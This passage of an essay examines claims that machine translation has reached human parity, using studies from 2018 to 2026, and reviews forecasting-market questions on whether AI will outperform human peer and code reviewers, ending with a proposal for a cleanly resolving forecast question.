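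Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, did so within months. They asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations as single sentences and as whole articles. The table shows which version conveyed the meaning of the Chinese better.

| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
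| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference on single sentences could easily be due to chance, as in Microsoft's study, but on whole articles the translators significantly preferred the human version. Some errors are invisible in a single sentence. In an article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", any of which might pass by itself.

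Another weakness of the test was that half of its Chinese texts were translations from English, and translations tend to be simpler than original writing. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that human translations had a significant lead on texts originally written in Chinese, even in Microsoft's own ratings. It also found that professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine translations.

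Further claims of parity followed at a 2019 translation competition. For German to English, judges compared translations with a reference written by another human translator. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that this may have penalised the human translation merely because it differed from the reference. Code review tests that accept only one reviewer's fix have a similar flaw.

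If parity means finding no significant difference, a careless study is more likely to declare it than a careful one, because a small or noisy test will often miss a real difference. MASAI's rule instead required the researchers to rule out a rise of more than 20%, which takes more data and precision.

The 2018 claim was premature, but machines did catch up on many kinds of text. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with whole documents, difficult source texts and professional judges. The human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Some of those human translations may have been mediocre, but these results are much better evidence than the 2018 study had.

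Even so, the answer depends on what the test measures. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading systems beat a human translation on accuracy but lose to it on fluency. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples that most leading models get wrong, each with rules describing the mistake to look for. The best model passed about 42% of a subset chosen for evaluation. In one example, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre record, but leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word.

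The scores depended heavily on whether the judges knew the rules. In a sample of the examples, people scored the human translations at 81.4 out of 100 and the best model's at 77.0. When the judges could see the rules, the human translations scored 90.8 and the model's scored 68.1. General AI judges without the rules mostly rated that model above the human translators. A comparison of reviewers likewise needs judges who have information the reviewers lacked, such as a failing test or an author's later correction.

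Scoring translations is a kind of review, and researchers have compared people with machines at it. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) took one group of human raters as the standard and measured how well other people and automatic scorers agreed with it. The automatic scorers often did as well as the people or better. But Proietti and colleagues say it is premature to claim parity, partly because a scorer may only have learned the habits of the raters used as the standard. At the 2025 competition, automatic scoring placed one system first for all but one language pair, but that system did considerably worse with human judges.

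### Published forecasts

The public forecast closest to the crossover is AI researcher Richard Ngo's prediction that neural networks would do better than most peer reviewers by the end of 2025. People could bet on it in the Manifold market *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, where the probability was 70%, then 73%, during 2025.

Those figures are hard to interpret because the question resolved on Ngo's opinion. The person running it planned to ask Ngo in January 2026 whether readers prefer AI reviews when they don't know who wrote them, and whether AI is better at spotting important errors. If Ngo's two answers differed, the question would resolve to 50%. A trader who expected AI to win on preference but lose on errors should therefore have bet towards 50%, and an observer would have read that as uncertainty.

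The traders also disagreed about the baseline. The question compared AI with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR conference. Its creator estimated that more than 10% of the reviews of rejected papers from one year made no substantial comment on the paper's content. One trader objected that much of the value of peer review lies in a few papers with serious technical flaws, and compared a reviewer who does well only on the other papers to a bomb detector that always reports no bomb. It is reasonable to forecast both how AI compares with the median reviewer and how well it catches serious flaws, but these need separate questions.

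Another Manifold question, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, tested Ngo's prediction that AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. The question's creator asked people for counterexamples, judged them personally and resolved it to "no" in January 2026. A claim about every task is easier to judge because one clear counterexample refutes it.

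Broad wording can also leave a question with no answer. Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* asked about forecasting on the Metaculus site. The community estimated August 2032, but the question was annulled. By contrast, Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* specifies an opponent, an event (a forecasting tournament) and a deadline of 2030. Its forecast probability stood at 98%.

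That second question should resolve cleanly, but it is easy to satisfy. A single win by any AI system in any qualifying tournament is enough, and more tournaments mean more chances to win by luck. A question asking whether "any study" will find AI ahead at review would have the same fault, and some published studies would arguably satisfy it already.

### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

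A usable question might be: "Will the first study to meet these conditions find that AI has higher recall than the human reviewers?" The conditions could be:

- The study covers at least 300 confirmed failures in code changes written after the AI's training data ended, along with at least 300 sound changes.
- The researchers publish their plan before collecting any reviews.
- The human reviewers are professional developers with at least five years' experience. They have an hour per change, can run the code and receive the same instructions as the AI.
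- People and AI work separately, and judges who don't know the source of each finding decide whether it is real.
- The AI raises no more false alarms per sound change than the people do, and costs no more than $25 per change.

Limiting the question to the first such study keeps a lucky later result from deciding it. Publishing the plan in advance makes it harder for a company to run five studies and announce only the best. The training cut-off prevents the AI from remembering the fixes.

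The question also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the study. If it resolved to "no" in that case, the forecast would depend on whether anyone funds a study as well as on how good AI reviewers are. It would be better to annul the question if no qualifying study appears by a fixed date, such as the end of 2029, and to ask separately whether one will appear by then. Further questions could change one condition at a time, for example by giving the human reviewers a full day or counting only severe failures.

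The person who writes the question could also arrange the study. Having one reviewer spend an hour on each of 600 changes would cost $60,000 at $100 an hour, plus the judges' time. A company deciding whether to drop human review could easily afford that.
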